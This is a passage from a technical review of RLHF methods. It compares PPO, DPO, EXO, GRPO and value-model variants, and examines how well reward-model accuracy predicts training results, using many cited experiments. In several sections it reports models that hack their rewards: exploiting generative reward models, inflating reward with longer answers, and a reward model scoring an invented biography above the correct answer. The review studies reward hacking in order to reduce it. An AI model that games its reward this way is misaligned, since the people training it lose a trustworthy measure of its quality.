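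Neither PAR nor BSPO would have helped with the invented biography of Zou Kai that Fudan's reward model scored above the correct answer. PAR would have narrowed the gap between the two scores but kept the false answer ahead. BSPO would probably have accepted the false answer, because it used ordinary words in a familiar form. Such errors have to be corrected in the preference data or the reward model. The direct evidence is weakest for corrections at those stages, because most of these experiments measured which answer a judge preferred and did not check whether its claims were true.

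## Whether online PPO beats training on ranked or fixed answers

Most of the groups that worked on reward hacking kept PPO and assumed it was worth the trouble. RRHF, PRO and DPO replace it, on the reasoning that PPO's reward model learns what people like from a set of comparisons, so a model trained directly on those comparisons should do about as well with much less computation.

Defenders of PPO predict that training on answers collected beforehand (offline training) will work less well, because it never corrects the new mistakes a model makes as it changes. PPO trains online, on answers the current model has just written, so it can penalise those mistakes as they appear. Early comparisons did not settle the question, because the PPO baselines in the RRHF, RAFT and PRO papers were weak, and PPO led DPO by only 0.07 points out of 10 on Zhipu's larger model.

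PPO differs from offline DPO both in learning from newly generated answers and in using reinforcement learning, and people comparing them also tend to treat these two differences as one. A method can have one without the other. RAFT, for instance, has the model generate new answers in every round but trains it on them with plain fine-tuning. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) therefore lists RAFT as an online, "SFT-like" method.

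### Answers that DPO's loss ignores

In April 2024, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argued that DPO can come to favour answers that its training data never covered. The team, based mainly at Tsinghua, gave an example with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. The data contain one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. If the trained model gives these two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

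$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

This loss is zero whenever $b$ is zero, however small $a$ is. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore has zero loss, although nobody has judged the third answer. PPO cannot produce such a model, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference model never gives.

The example makes PPO look safer than it is, since a real language model gives every answer some probability. Suppose the reference model gives the third answer 0.1% of the time, and the reward model, which was not trained on such answers, scores it 1 point above the first. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the ideal policy under PPO's objective is about 44 times as likely to give the third answer as the first. PPO's advantage over offline DPO is that it scores the answers the model writes during training and measures their drift from the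 reference model.

### Tsinghua's tests on dialogue, safety and code

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogues with each method and scored the results with a reward model not used in training. RRHF (0.523) and PRO (0.529) scored no higher than the SFT model (0.532), while DPO reached 0.611 and PPO 0.718. Iterative DPO, in which the model generates new answers and a reward model labels them, reached 0.678, so training on new answers closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answers beat DPO's by 42% to 30% and iterative DPO's by 36% to 28%.

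The safety test used Peking University's Safe RLHF data. A model fine-tuned on Alpaca's examples gave safe answers 55.4% of the time after DPO and 99.5% after PPO. Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised the DPO figure to 71.8%, and two rounds of iterative DPO, which trains on fresh answers, raised it to 99.7%. But after four rounds the iterative model's helpfulness score was −2.96, while PPO reached 4.47 from the same starting model.

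The researchers also looked for the settings that make PPO work and found three that mattered. The first rescales the advantages in each batch to a common mean and spread. The second is a larger batch. The third moves the reference model slowly towards the policy model during training, so that the KL penalty limits the speed of change more than the total distance. They added these one at a time, using Llama 2 7B for dialogue and Code Llama 34B for APPS, a set of programming problems on which the model gets five attempts:

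| Version | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory (%) | APPS, competition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6 | 3.9 |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 1.1 |
| + rescaled advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 | 4.6 |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 7.5 |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 9.1 |

All three made a big difference on code but hardly any on dialogue, where even the baseline PPO run beat iterative DPO. The moving reference model also loosens the restraint that Fudan considered essential. Loosening it is less risky on code, where tests supply the reward.

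The code results look like the strongest evidence for PPO. On the introductory APPS problems, iterative DPO scored 34.2%, below the SFT model. On CodeContest, a harder set, PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, compared with 15.2% for the SFT model, 3.2% for iterative DPO and none for offline DPO. Xu and colleagues report that the offline DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, however, PPO scored 29.4% on the introductory problems, slightly less than the SFT model's 30.0%.

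These rewards came from running tests, so the results are weak evidence about learning from human preferences. The APPS comparison also doesn't test fresh answers alone, because when all five of the model's attempts at a problem failed, the researchers gave iterative DPO a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred answer. They write that this happened for many problems. A score of zero also looks more like a failed run than a limit of the method, since later teams used DPO with fresh answers to improve models at mathematics.

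### Spreading probability or concentrating it

Two months earlier, another Tsinghua group working with Zhipu had found a different fault in DPO. It concerns the direction in which DPO measures its distance from $\pi^*$, the ideal policy in DPO's own derivation. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, proved that maximising the KL-penalised reward amounts to minimising the first of these two quantities, while DPO, extended to many answers per prompt, minimises the second:

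$$\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)} \qquad\qquad \sum_y \pi^*(y)\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Both quantities are zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so the choice between them matters only if the model can't reproduce the ideal policy exactly. Suppose the ideal policy gives 49.5% to each of two good kinds of answer and 1% to a muddled mixture of the two, but the model can only spread its probability evenly over the three kinds or give 98% to one good kind and 1% to each of the others. The RLHF quantity is 0.91 for the even spread and 0.63 for the concentrated policy, so RLHF favors the concentrated policy. The DPO quantity is 0.36 for the even spread and 1.59 for the concentrated policy, so DPO favors the even spread, and a third of the model's answers are then muddled.

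The group's method, EXO, minimises the same quantity as RLHF but without reinforcement learning. It samples several answers from the SFT model, turns their rewards into target probabilities, and trains the policy model to match them. In a test on film reviews, where a classifier supplied the true reward, EXO achieved a higher reward than DPO at the same KL divergence. DPO improved when trained on four answers per prompt, then got worse with eight. On one prompt chosen at random, DPO gave too much probability to answers that were unlikely under the SFT model, as the theory predicts.

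Ji and colleagues then trained 2.8-billion-parameter models on human preferences. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose each method's output over the answer people had preferred in the dataset:

| Method | Learns from | Summaries (%) | Dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Human-labelled pairs | 30.5 | 37.0 |
| EXO | Human-labelled pairs | 55.0 | 51.0 |
| DPO | SFT answers with reward scores | 41.0 | 49.0 |
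| EXO | SFT answers with reward scores | 64.0 | 60.0 |
| PPO | Its own latest answers with reward scores | 52.0 | 52.0 |

The comparison on scored answers tests the theory better than the one on labelled pairs, where EXO also softens the labels and standard DPO does not. EXO's lead over PPO is evidence against the view that online reinforcement learning is necessary, because EXO used neither reinforcement learning nor answers generated during training. However, the result depends on how well the team ran PPO, and the largest model tested had 6 billion parameters.

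### New answers and new labels

"Online" has another meaning in RLHF theory. In December 2023, RAFT's lead authors and colleagues, some of them linked to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, used it for training that collects new human labels along the way. By this definition, PPO with a fixed reward model is offline, even though the model keeps generating new answers during training.

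Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, assumed that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and that the trainer can compute the best policy for any reward under the KL penalty. Under these assumptions, a fixed dataset leads to a good policy only if its comparisons cover the features that distinguish the best policy's answers from the reference model's. Collecting new labels during training helps because, as the policy improves, its answers become more like the best policy's, so people's comparisons cover more of those features.

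If the original data are too narrow even for that, a second policy can generate answers whose rewards are most uncertain. Getting within $\epsilon$ of the best policy then takes roughly $d^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on the range of the rewards, so halving the error takes four times as many labels. Estimating that uncertainty for a neural network is an open problem, so in practice the researchers used substitutes such as best-of-n sampling. The theory gives no reason to prefer PPO to DPO, since either can be used to compute the policy.

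The team's main experiment gave both methods the same number of labels. Offline DPO trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 77,000 comparisons. The iterative version began with 25,000 and collected 52,000 more over three rounds, using a large reward model in place of human labelers. Offline DPO reached a true reward of 2.15, and the iterative version reached 2.67. GPT-4 preferred the iterative version by 42 to 13, with 45 ties.

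A third method separates the effect of new answers from that of new labels. It trained a reward model on the original comparisons, used it to label new answers in several stages, and reached 2.59. That is about 85% of the improvement, with no new labels except the reward model's. Length explains little of this gain, because the model's answers were about as long as offline DPO's (240 and 241 on average), while the iterative version's averaged 263.

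### Changing one thing at a time

Google DeepMind ran a cleaner test of sampling in May 2024. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues) used one loss throughout, a close relative of DPO's, and changed only whether the answers came from a fixed dataset or from the current model. Online training reached higher peak performance on all four preference datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. It did so even though the setup favoured offline training, because the researchers pooled offline results over many settings and hardly tuned the online version.

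The study found that neither wider coverage nor better answers in the fixed dataset could by itself explain the gap, which suggests that the coverage theory is incomplete. Offline training did improve when the data resembled the starting model's own answers. Models trained offline were better than those trained online at picking the preferred answer of a pair, but worse at writing one. The study did not equalise computation between the two methods, and a preference model judged the results.

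Meta's researchers added reinforcement learning to the comparison. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on its own answers, varying how often the model that wrote the answers was replaced by the latest version. They also ran GRPO with fresh answers at every step. A learned reward model scored ordinary user requests, and a program checked the mathematics. GPT-4o judged the first two tests below, the first with a correction for length:

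| Training method | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard | Math500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| DPO, answers written once | 38.3 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, writer updated every 10 steps | 59.4 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| DPO, writer updated every step | 60.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO, writer updated every step | 55.0 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Training on freshly generated answers made a large difference, while switching from DPO to reinforcement learning had a small and inconsistent effect. The answers did not have to come from the latest version of the model. On mathematics, training scored 58.9% when the model generating the answers was updated only every 100 steps. These results are the best evidence that most of the benefit credited to PPO comes from training online. But Lanchantin and colleagues did not test PPO itself, and its value model might still add something.

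### Selection against GRPO

In the 2025 mathematics experiments by Xiong and colleagues, every method learned from newly written answers. RAFT with PPO's ratio and clipping trailed GRPO by only 0.2 points on the Qwen model and 0.8 on the smaller Llama model. On Qwen, iterative DPO reached 48.8%, compared with 56.3% for GRPO and 23.6% for the untrained model.

The update rule still matters, but reinforcement learning is not consistently better. Plain policy-gradient training scored 24.2% on Llama, below RAFT with clipping. DAPO's higher clipping limit slowed RAFT's loss of variety and improved its later results. With a learned reward model instead of checked answers, copying the highest-scoring answer may be riskier, because that answer is also the most likely to have been scored too high by mistake.

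*Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) returns to human preferences but does not settle whether PPO beats DPO. It compares PPO, GRPO and DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness data, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. DPO moved least from the reference model, with a KL divergence of 0.079, compared with about 0.43 for PPO and roughly twice that for GRPO. The study reports no reward for DPO because DPO does not produce one during training, and it did not score the finished model's answers to compare their quality. DPO's small KL divergence could therefore mean either that it is efficient or that it learned little.

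### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies compares update rules on both old and newly generated answers, using human preferences and including a well-tuned PPO run. Such an experiment would give every method the same starting model, comparisons, reward model and computing budget. It would train RAFT, DPO, EXO, GRPO and PPO on answers generated once, every ten steps and at every step, skipping any combination that an algorithm can't handle. People would then compare final answers of similar length, since most existing evidence comes from automatic judges.

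If PPO still performed better when the other methods trained on equally fresh answers, the advantage would come from reinforcement learning or the value model. If online DPO or EXO matched it, developers could drop PPO and just keep sampling fresh answers during training. A second set of runs should compare collecting all the human labels at the start with collecting the same number over several rounds, because an outdated reward model may score fresh answers wrongly and mislead training under any update rule.

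## When a value model is worth its cost

ReMax and GRPO saved memory by dropping PPO's value model, but lost a way to judge the parts of an answer separately. Suppose a model reasons correctly for 2,000 tokens, then makes a mistake and gets the wrong result. GRPO makes all the tokens less likely. An accurate value model might predict a 70% chance of success before the mistake and 20% after it, so training would concentrate on the mistake. An inaccurate one might place the drop at a sound step, which training would then discourage.

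Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the task. The evidence covers chat replies under a hundred tokens long, math solutions of several thousand tokens, and agents that use tools over many turns.

### Short replies to chat prompts

In February 2024, the month DeepSeek introduced GRPO, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues at the Canadian company Cohere questioned whether RLHF needed PPO at all. In *Back to Basics* (2024), they argued that PPO's safeguards suit networks that start out random, whose updates are very noisy. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible next tokens, so its updates should be less noisy. There is therefore less reason to accept a value model's errors in exchange for steadier estimates.

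They first varied $\lambda$ in generalized advantage estimation, where higher values rely more on the observed reward. With Llama 7B on Anthropic's dialogues, the reward rose with every increase in $\lambda$, up to the maximum of 1. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm.

The main experiment also used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each method's output with reference summaries or with the dialogue answers people had preferred:

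| Method | Value model | Summaries, Pythia (%) | Dialogue, Pythia (%) | Dialogue, Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient with $\lambda = 1$ | Yes | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, average of past rewards as baseline | No | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | No | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

RLOO takes each answer's score and subtracts the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. Part of its lead comes from sampling four answers where the other methods sample one. When RLOO and RAFT both sampled four answers, RLOO also beat RAFT in all three settings, though by less than five points.

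The second and third rows are the best test of the value model, because both methods use the observed reward and differ mainly in the baseline. The value model brought no improvement in that comparison. But on Llama, most of PPO's deficit disappeared even though the value model was still in use. The deficit apparently came less from having a value model than from relying on its predictions, or from some other part of PPO.

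PPO also did suspiciously badly. Its Llama answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, which looks more like a failed run than a fair test of PPO. Ahmadian and colleagues used no human judges and did not study overoptimization. Their evidence is still direct, because the rewards came from human preferences, and it suggests that training a model to write short chat replies doesn't require a value model.

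### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

A year later, ByteDance tried PPO on competition mathematics, where a rule checked the final answer. Accuracy fell as soon as training started and the answers became much shorter. The rule had no preference for short answers, so Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, looked for the cause in the advantages. PPO computes them as

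$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

where $V_t$ is the value model's prediction before token $t$ and $r_t$ is any reward for that token.

They found two faults. The first came from the common practice of starting the value model as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers, so it gives low scores to unfinished ones. The value model's predictions therefore rise simply because the answer is becoming more complete. If they rise by 0.01 per token and $\lambda$ is 0.95, an early token gets about 0.2 of undeserved advantage, while a token ten places from the end gets only about 0.08. The policy model learned to favour the early tokens, and its answers got shorter.

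The second fault let errors in the value model persist. PPO for language models normally does not discount later rewards, but $\lambda$ has a similar effect on the value model's training targets. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, in the target for a token 100 tokens before the end. In an answer thousands of tokens long, the targets for early tokens therefore come almost entirely from the value model's own predictions for later tokens, including the errors in those predictions.

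ByteDance's version, VC-PPO, has a fix for each fault. Before PPO starts, ByteDance freezes the policy model and has it write answers while the value model learns to predict their actual results. Fudan had also trained the value model alone first, but ByteDance continued past the point where the error stops falling quickly. The researchers believe the value model learns which tokens are promising during the slower phase that follows. Training the value model alone for 100 steps worked better than for 50 or 150.

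The other repair uses two values of $\lambda$. The value model learns with $\lambda$ at 1, so the final reward reaches every token undiminished, while the policy model keeps a lower $\lambda$ to make its updates steadier. Yuan and colleagues argue mathematically that this adds no bias to the policy's updates. That is true of the prediction subtracted at the current token, but with $\lambda$ below 1 the estimate also includes predictions at later tokens. Errors in those predictions can still bias the updates, so the method still needs an accurate value model.

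On AIME problems, with answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 5.6% with ordinary PPO, 35.8% with GRPO and 41.9% with VC-PPO. Changing only the policy's $\lambda$ gave these results:

| Policy's $\lambda$ | AIME (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1.0 | 29.4 |

With λ set to 1, the value model serves only as a baseline, and ByteDance's result was worse than GRPO's. It beat GRPO only when the policy also learned from changes in the value model's predictions within an answer. This is good evidence that crediting individual tokens helped, whereas Cohere had found that 1 was best. ByteDance's answers were much longer than Cohere's, but ByteDance had also trained its value model more carefully, so length may not fully explain the difference.

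With twice the answer length, VC-PPO beat GRPO by 48.8% to 38.9% on AIME 2024. The two scored within a point of each other on science questions and programming problems, so the benefit was largely limited to the kind of problem that dominated the training data.

### VAPO's lead over DAPO

GRPO was a fairly weak baseline, because DAPO's changes soon raised its AIME score on the same Qwen model to 50%. In April 2025, *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) made further changes to ByteDance's PPO and reached 60%.

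Their main new idea was to let the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the answer's length $l$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.05, $\lambda$ is 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The weights in the sum for $A_t$ then add up to about 50 and 500, so each token's advantage depends mainly on the next twentieth of the answer. With a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95, it depends mainly on the next 20 or so tokens, however long the answer is. Even with the new rule, the final reward has almost no direct weight at the start of a long answer, so its effect there has to come through the value model's estimates.

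The team removed its seven changes one at a time:

| Removed from VAPO | Concerns the value model's use or training | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 60 |
| Value pre-training | Yes | 11 |
| Separate $\lambda$ for policy and value model | Yes | 33 |
| Length-dependent $\lambda$ | Yes | 45 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | No | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token | No | 53 |
| Extra fine-tuning on correct answers | No | 54 |
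| Sixteen answers per problem | No | 55 |

VAPO performed worse than DAPO when any one of the first three repairs was removed. A badly trained value model can therefore be worse than none, even with every other improvement in place.

The ten-point lead over DAPO is harder to interpret because VAPO also added fine-tuning on correct answers, which was worth about six points. It took the clipping limit and equal token weights from DAPO. Yue and colleagues did not isolate the value model's contribution by running VAPO with a group average in its place. VAPO was reliable, with three runs all peaking at 60 or 61, and it matched DAPO's score in 60% of the training steps, though each step takes more compute because there is a second model to train.

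### When the environment answers back

ReMax argued against value models partly because text generation is predictable, but an agent's work is not. The agent runs a program or searches the web, then decides what to do next based on a result it did not write.

*Learning Without Critics?* (De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) tested GRPO outside language modelling, on classical control tasks. PPO with a value model clearly beat every method without one on four of five tasks, including a simulated humanoid. The exception was balancing a pole on a cart, where episodes are short. GRPO did about as well as subtracting the batch's average reward.

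This supports the idea that value models help over long sequences of actions, but it is only indirect evidence for language models. The networks started untrained, and the groups came from episodes run in parallel, without the shared prompt that makes GRPO's comparisons meaningful. PPO also updated every 128 steps, while the other methods updated only after whole episodes.

### Why Zhipu went back to a value model

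Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Its announcement, *GLM-5.2* (Z.ai, 2026), presents it as a model for long coding projects, with a context of a million tokens. Earlier GLM models used GRPO. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the team switched to PPO with a value model because the new tasks ran so long that it split each attempt into pieces, which it could not easily average.

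When an agent's record grows too long, the attempt must be split into segments. The system compacts the earlier work into a shorter form, and the agent continues from there. If one attempt succeeds in two segments and earns 1, while another fails after eight segments and earns 0, the average reward is 0.5 when each attempt counts once but 0.2 when each segment does. Counting attempts avoids giving longer attempts more weight, but the later segments still start from different records, so they don't answer the same prompt. A group average doesn't account for whether a segment began in a promising or hopeless position, but a value model can make a separate prediction for each segment.

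*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason. It reports that Zhipu used its method, SAO, to train GLM-5.2 as an agent. (Hou also led the earlier ChatGLM-RLHF paper.) In asynchronous training, the policy model learns from attempts as they finish, while others are still running. GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group. If seven finish in ten minutes and the eighth takes two hours, the first seven come from an outdated version of the model by the time it trains on them. SAO makes one attempt per prompt and trains on it as soon as it finishes, so it has no group to supply a baseline.

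To make the value model good enough, the researchers pre-trained it on a large amount of data, updated it twice for every policy update and froze its attention layers, where training had been unstable. When computing advantages, they also skipped the text returned by tools, linking the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next. Predicting a value for each token worked better than predicting one for each turn.

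Starting from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, Hou and colleagues compared SAO with GRPO, giving both the same number of attempts per batch and the same rule for discarding tokens whose probability had changed too much:

| Test | GRPO (%) | SAO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, with Python | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME, with Python | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 27.0 | 29.8 |

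The lead on software is 2.8 points, or 14 of 500 problems, which could be partly luck. The discarding rule mattered at least as much as the value model for stability. Without the rule, GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps and VAPO after about 90, so a value model alone did not keep asynchronous training stable.

The same researchers simulated changing user preferences by having a language model reward one writing style and then another. SAO adapted faster than a method that used the average of recent rewards. Real users usually see only one reply to a prompt, which would make GRPO hard to use with them. However, the experiment included no people and no other value-model method. Hou and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to RLHF outside agent tasks.

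### A matched test on short and long tasks

Outsiders could not repeat SAO exactly, because Zhipu's pre-trained value model is not public. Researchers at the Chinese retailer JD.com therefore rebuilt the method without value pre-training. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same problems in two ways, once writing a solution in a single turn and once calling Python over several turns. The scores are averages over three years of AIME problems:

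| Method | Single turn (%) | With Python (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.6 | 61.8 |
| Value model without pre-training | 61.9 | 63.2 |
| Groups first, then value model | 67.0 | 64.6 |

The first two rows fit the idea that a value model helps more when an attempt has several turns, though the gaps are small and come from one model. Early in training, the value model hurt results on both tasks. Its predictions were less accurate than guessing the average result when policy training began, and after 100 steps, training with it trailed GRPO by 9.9 points on single-turn problems and 6.0 with Python.

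The third method starts with GRPO's group comparisons while the value model learns to predict which answers in a group succeed. Once the value model can rank them reliably, training switches to one attempt per prompt. The method beat GRPO even on single-turn problems. This agrees with ByteDance's evidence that a value model can help on such problems if it is ready before the policy depends on it.

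For long agent tasks, the comparisons by Zhipu's collaborators and JD.com are direct, but there are few of them, and none covers work lasting many hours. Zhipu kept the approach for its next model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (DeepLearning.AI, 2026) reports that this model used the same recipe in a larger and more varied set of environments.

DeepSeek, by contrast, was still using GRPO in April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2, to train the specialist models behind DeepSeek-V4. It had already modified GRPO in V3.2 to handle answers from older versions of the policy model, so training on stale data doesn't necessarily require bringing back a value model. The two companies' finished models differ in too many other ways for their scores to show which algorithm is better.

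## Whether a better reward model produces a better assistant

Besides changing the training algorithm, many Chinese groups tried to improve the reward. They usually measured progress by the reward model's accuracy on preference pairs and assumed that higher accuracy would lead to a better assistant. As early as 2023, Fudan found that a reward model whose accuracy had almost levelled off still gave poor PPO results. Later experiments showed that accuracy helps but only loosely predicts the outcome, because reward models with the same accuracy can train very different policy models.

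### Larger reward models brought small gains

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) examines which parts of RLHF improve with more computation. The team, from Tsinghua and Zhipu, trained more than 20 models, mostly starting from a 9-billion-parameter GLM-4 model. They varied the size of the reward and policy models, the number of prompts and the number of answers sampled per prompt. They trained the reward models on preferences for chat and on right-or-wrong labels for mathematics and code.

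| Reward model used in PPO | Answers per prompt | MATH (%) | Average of five tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | | 48.2 | 50.7 |
| 9B | 4 | 51.4 | 52.3 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| 9B | 16 | 52.8 | 53.0 |
| 32B | 16 | 53.3 | 53.6 |

The larger reward model raised PPO's average gain from 1.6 to 2.8 points with four answers per prompt, but only from 2.3 to 2.9 with 16. GRPO's average gains were similar.

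The questions in all five tests have correct answers. On AlignBench, which the team limited to questions outside mathematics and logic, the smaller reward model produced the better assistant. This result is the most directly relevant to RLHF, and it goes against the assumption that a bigger reward model is better. The researchers suspected that the larger model had fitted noise in the preference labels.

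PPO also did not take full advantage of the reward models' ability to identify good answers. Best-of-n improved results on reasoning tests far more than PPO did when PPO trained on the same number of answers. Adding prompts did not close the gap. The team collected more than 200,000 prompts, and the reward kept rising as PPO trained on them, but scores on MATH and on programming problems rose early and then levelled off.

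Larger policy models gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy model grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters. Larger models start with higher scores, which leaves less room to improve. A small reward model may also judge a large model's answers poorly, but the gains shrank with a 200-billion-parameter reward model too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

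### Better results from the same rewards

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance improved the policy model by changing the prompts instead of the reward model. They first added five million prompts to an existing one million, but the smaller of their two models scored 37.7 on an in-house test with or without them.

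This happened because many answers received higher rewards than they deserved. A generative reward model compared each answer with a reference, and a score above 0.5 meant it judged the answer better. About 90% of the new prompts produced scores above 0.5. When the researchers read these answers, they found that many were worse than the reference and that reward hacking was more frequent and severe at higher scores. They therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects. Keeping 20% or 50% gave worse results.

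The team also changed the order of training, because some rewards lasted longer than others before the policy model learned to exploit them:

| Source of the reward | When test scores stopped improving |
|---|---|
| Programs that check the answer, such as code tests | Not during the run |
| Generative reward model with a known correct answer | About step 2,800 |
| Generative reward model with the best of several SFT answers | About step 2,100 |

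Training began with code, then added mathematics, and finally creative writing and other general tasks. This order let the policy model learn from the reliable rewards before it began to exploit the weakest one.

The two changes together raised overall scores by 1.1 to 1.4 points on two in-house test sets, for models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters. Human raters' scores for the larger model rose from 64.4 to 67.6, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The gains in creative writing and instruction following were smaller and could be due to chance. On the harder test set, choosing the prompts accounted for 1.1 of the larger model's 1.4 points. The test sets are private, but the human ratings are better evidence than most studies of reward models offer.

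### Two benchmarks built to predict training results

Earlier benchmarks often paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's. A reward model could do well on them by recognising the strong model's style, without evaluating the content of either answer. In October 2024, two teams with members at Fudan published harder tests.

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write most of the right and wrong answers, so that the two often differed only in a small error. In one example, a reward model gives a score of 4.48 to a correct answer in which Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the answer false but lowers the score only to 4.47. A longer answer with the same mistake scores 4.66.

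The researchers also rewrote every answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. The highest-ranked reward model, from Skywork, chose the right answer 74.7% of the time when both answers had the same style, 89.0% when the right answer had the more elaborate style, and 46.6% when the wrong answer did. On mathematics, that last figure was 28.4%.

Liu and colleagues tested whether these scores predict the results of training, using four reward models and the policy models that PPO had trained with them. RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the policy models' performance on mathematics, code and safety, compared with 0.21 for the older RewardBench. If there were no real relation, a correlation as large as 0.55 would still appear about 7% of the time, though the paper's abstract calls it strong. The researchers also used the hard comparisons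 for mathematics and safety but the matched-style ones for code, which may have raised the correlation.

For *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) took a wide range of requests from real users, covering 37 kinds of helpfulness task and 12 categories of harm. They collected answers from 14 language models and had GPT-4 score them. On a sample of answer pairs, human annotators agreed with GPT-4's ranking 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness.

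RMB also has a best-of-n test, in which the reward model must rank a good answer above every worse answer in a list. A model that judges each pair correctly 80% of the time would rank the good answer above three worse ones only 51% of the time if its errors were independent. GPT-4o, the best judge overall, chose correctly on 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs but passed only 63.9% of the lists.

Zhou and colleagues then used reward models to choose among five answers to prompts from other benchmarks. RMB's rankings of the models correlated positively with the quality of the chosen answers. Its lists usually predicted that quality better than its pairs, and RewardBench predicted it poorly. The team did not run PPO, which they considered slow and unstable, so they did not test training on the answers.

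### How closely accuracy and training results agree

That difference matters, as researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu found. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the gold standard for the other nine. They then measured how much of the possible improvement each reward model delivered:

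$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies are trained on the imperfect reward model and on the gold one. If training on the gold model raises the score by 2 points and training on the imperfect one raises it by 1.5, the imperfect model delivers 75% of the possible gain.

Accuracy's rank correlation with this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Reward models of similar accuracy still gave quite different results. The experiment probably overstates how well accuracy predicts results, because the reward models differed only in the number of wrong labels, and wrong labels directly lower accuracy. Developers choose between reward models that also differ in their base models and biases. The benchmark gains of projects such as WorldPM and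 Skywork-Reward-V2 may therefore only partly carry over to PPO.

Work outside China found the same split. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025) predicted best-of-n results well, but RLHF results also depended on whether the reward model and policy model came from the same family. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that larger reward models trained better chat models, although a higher RewardBench score did not always help. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

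*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) makes the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than the most accurate ones. NVIDIA's results and Zhipu's reasoning tests suggest that this does not always hold.

### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

In 2026, two Chinese teams read the critiques written by generative reward models to find what accuracy doesn't measure. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) at StepFun and Tsinghua took two of these reward models, whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than a point, and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The reward rose in both runs, but one policy model improved and the other collapsed.

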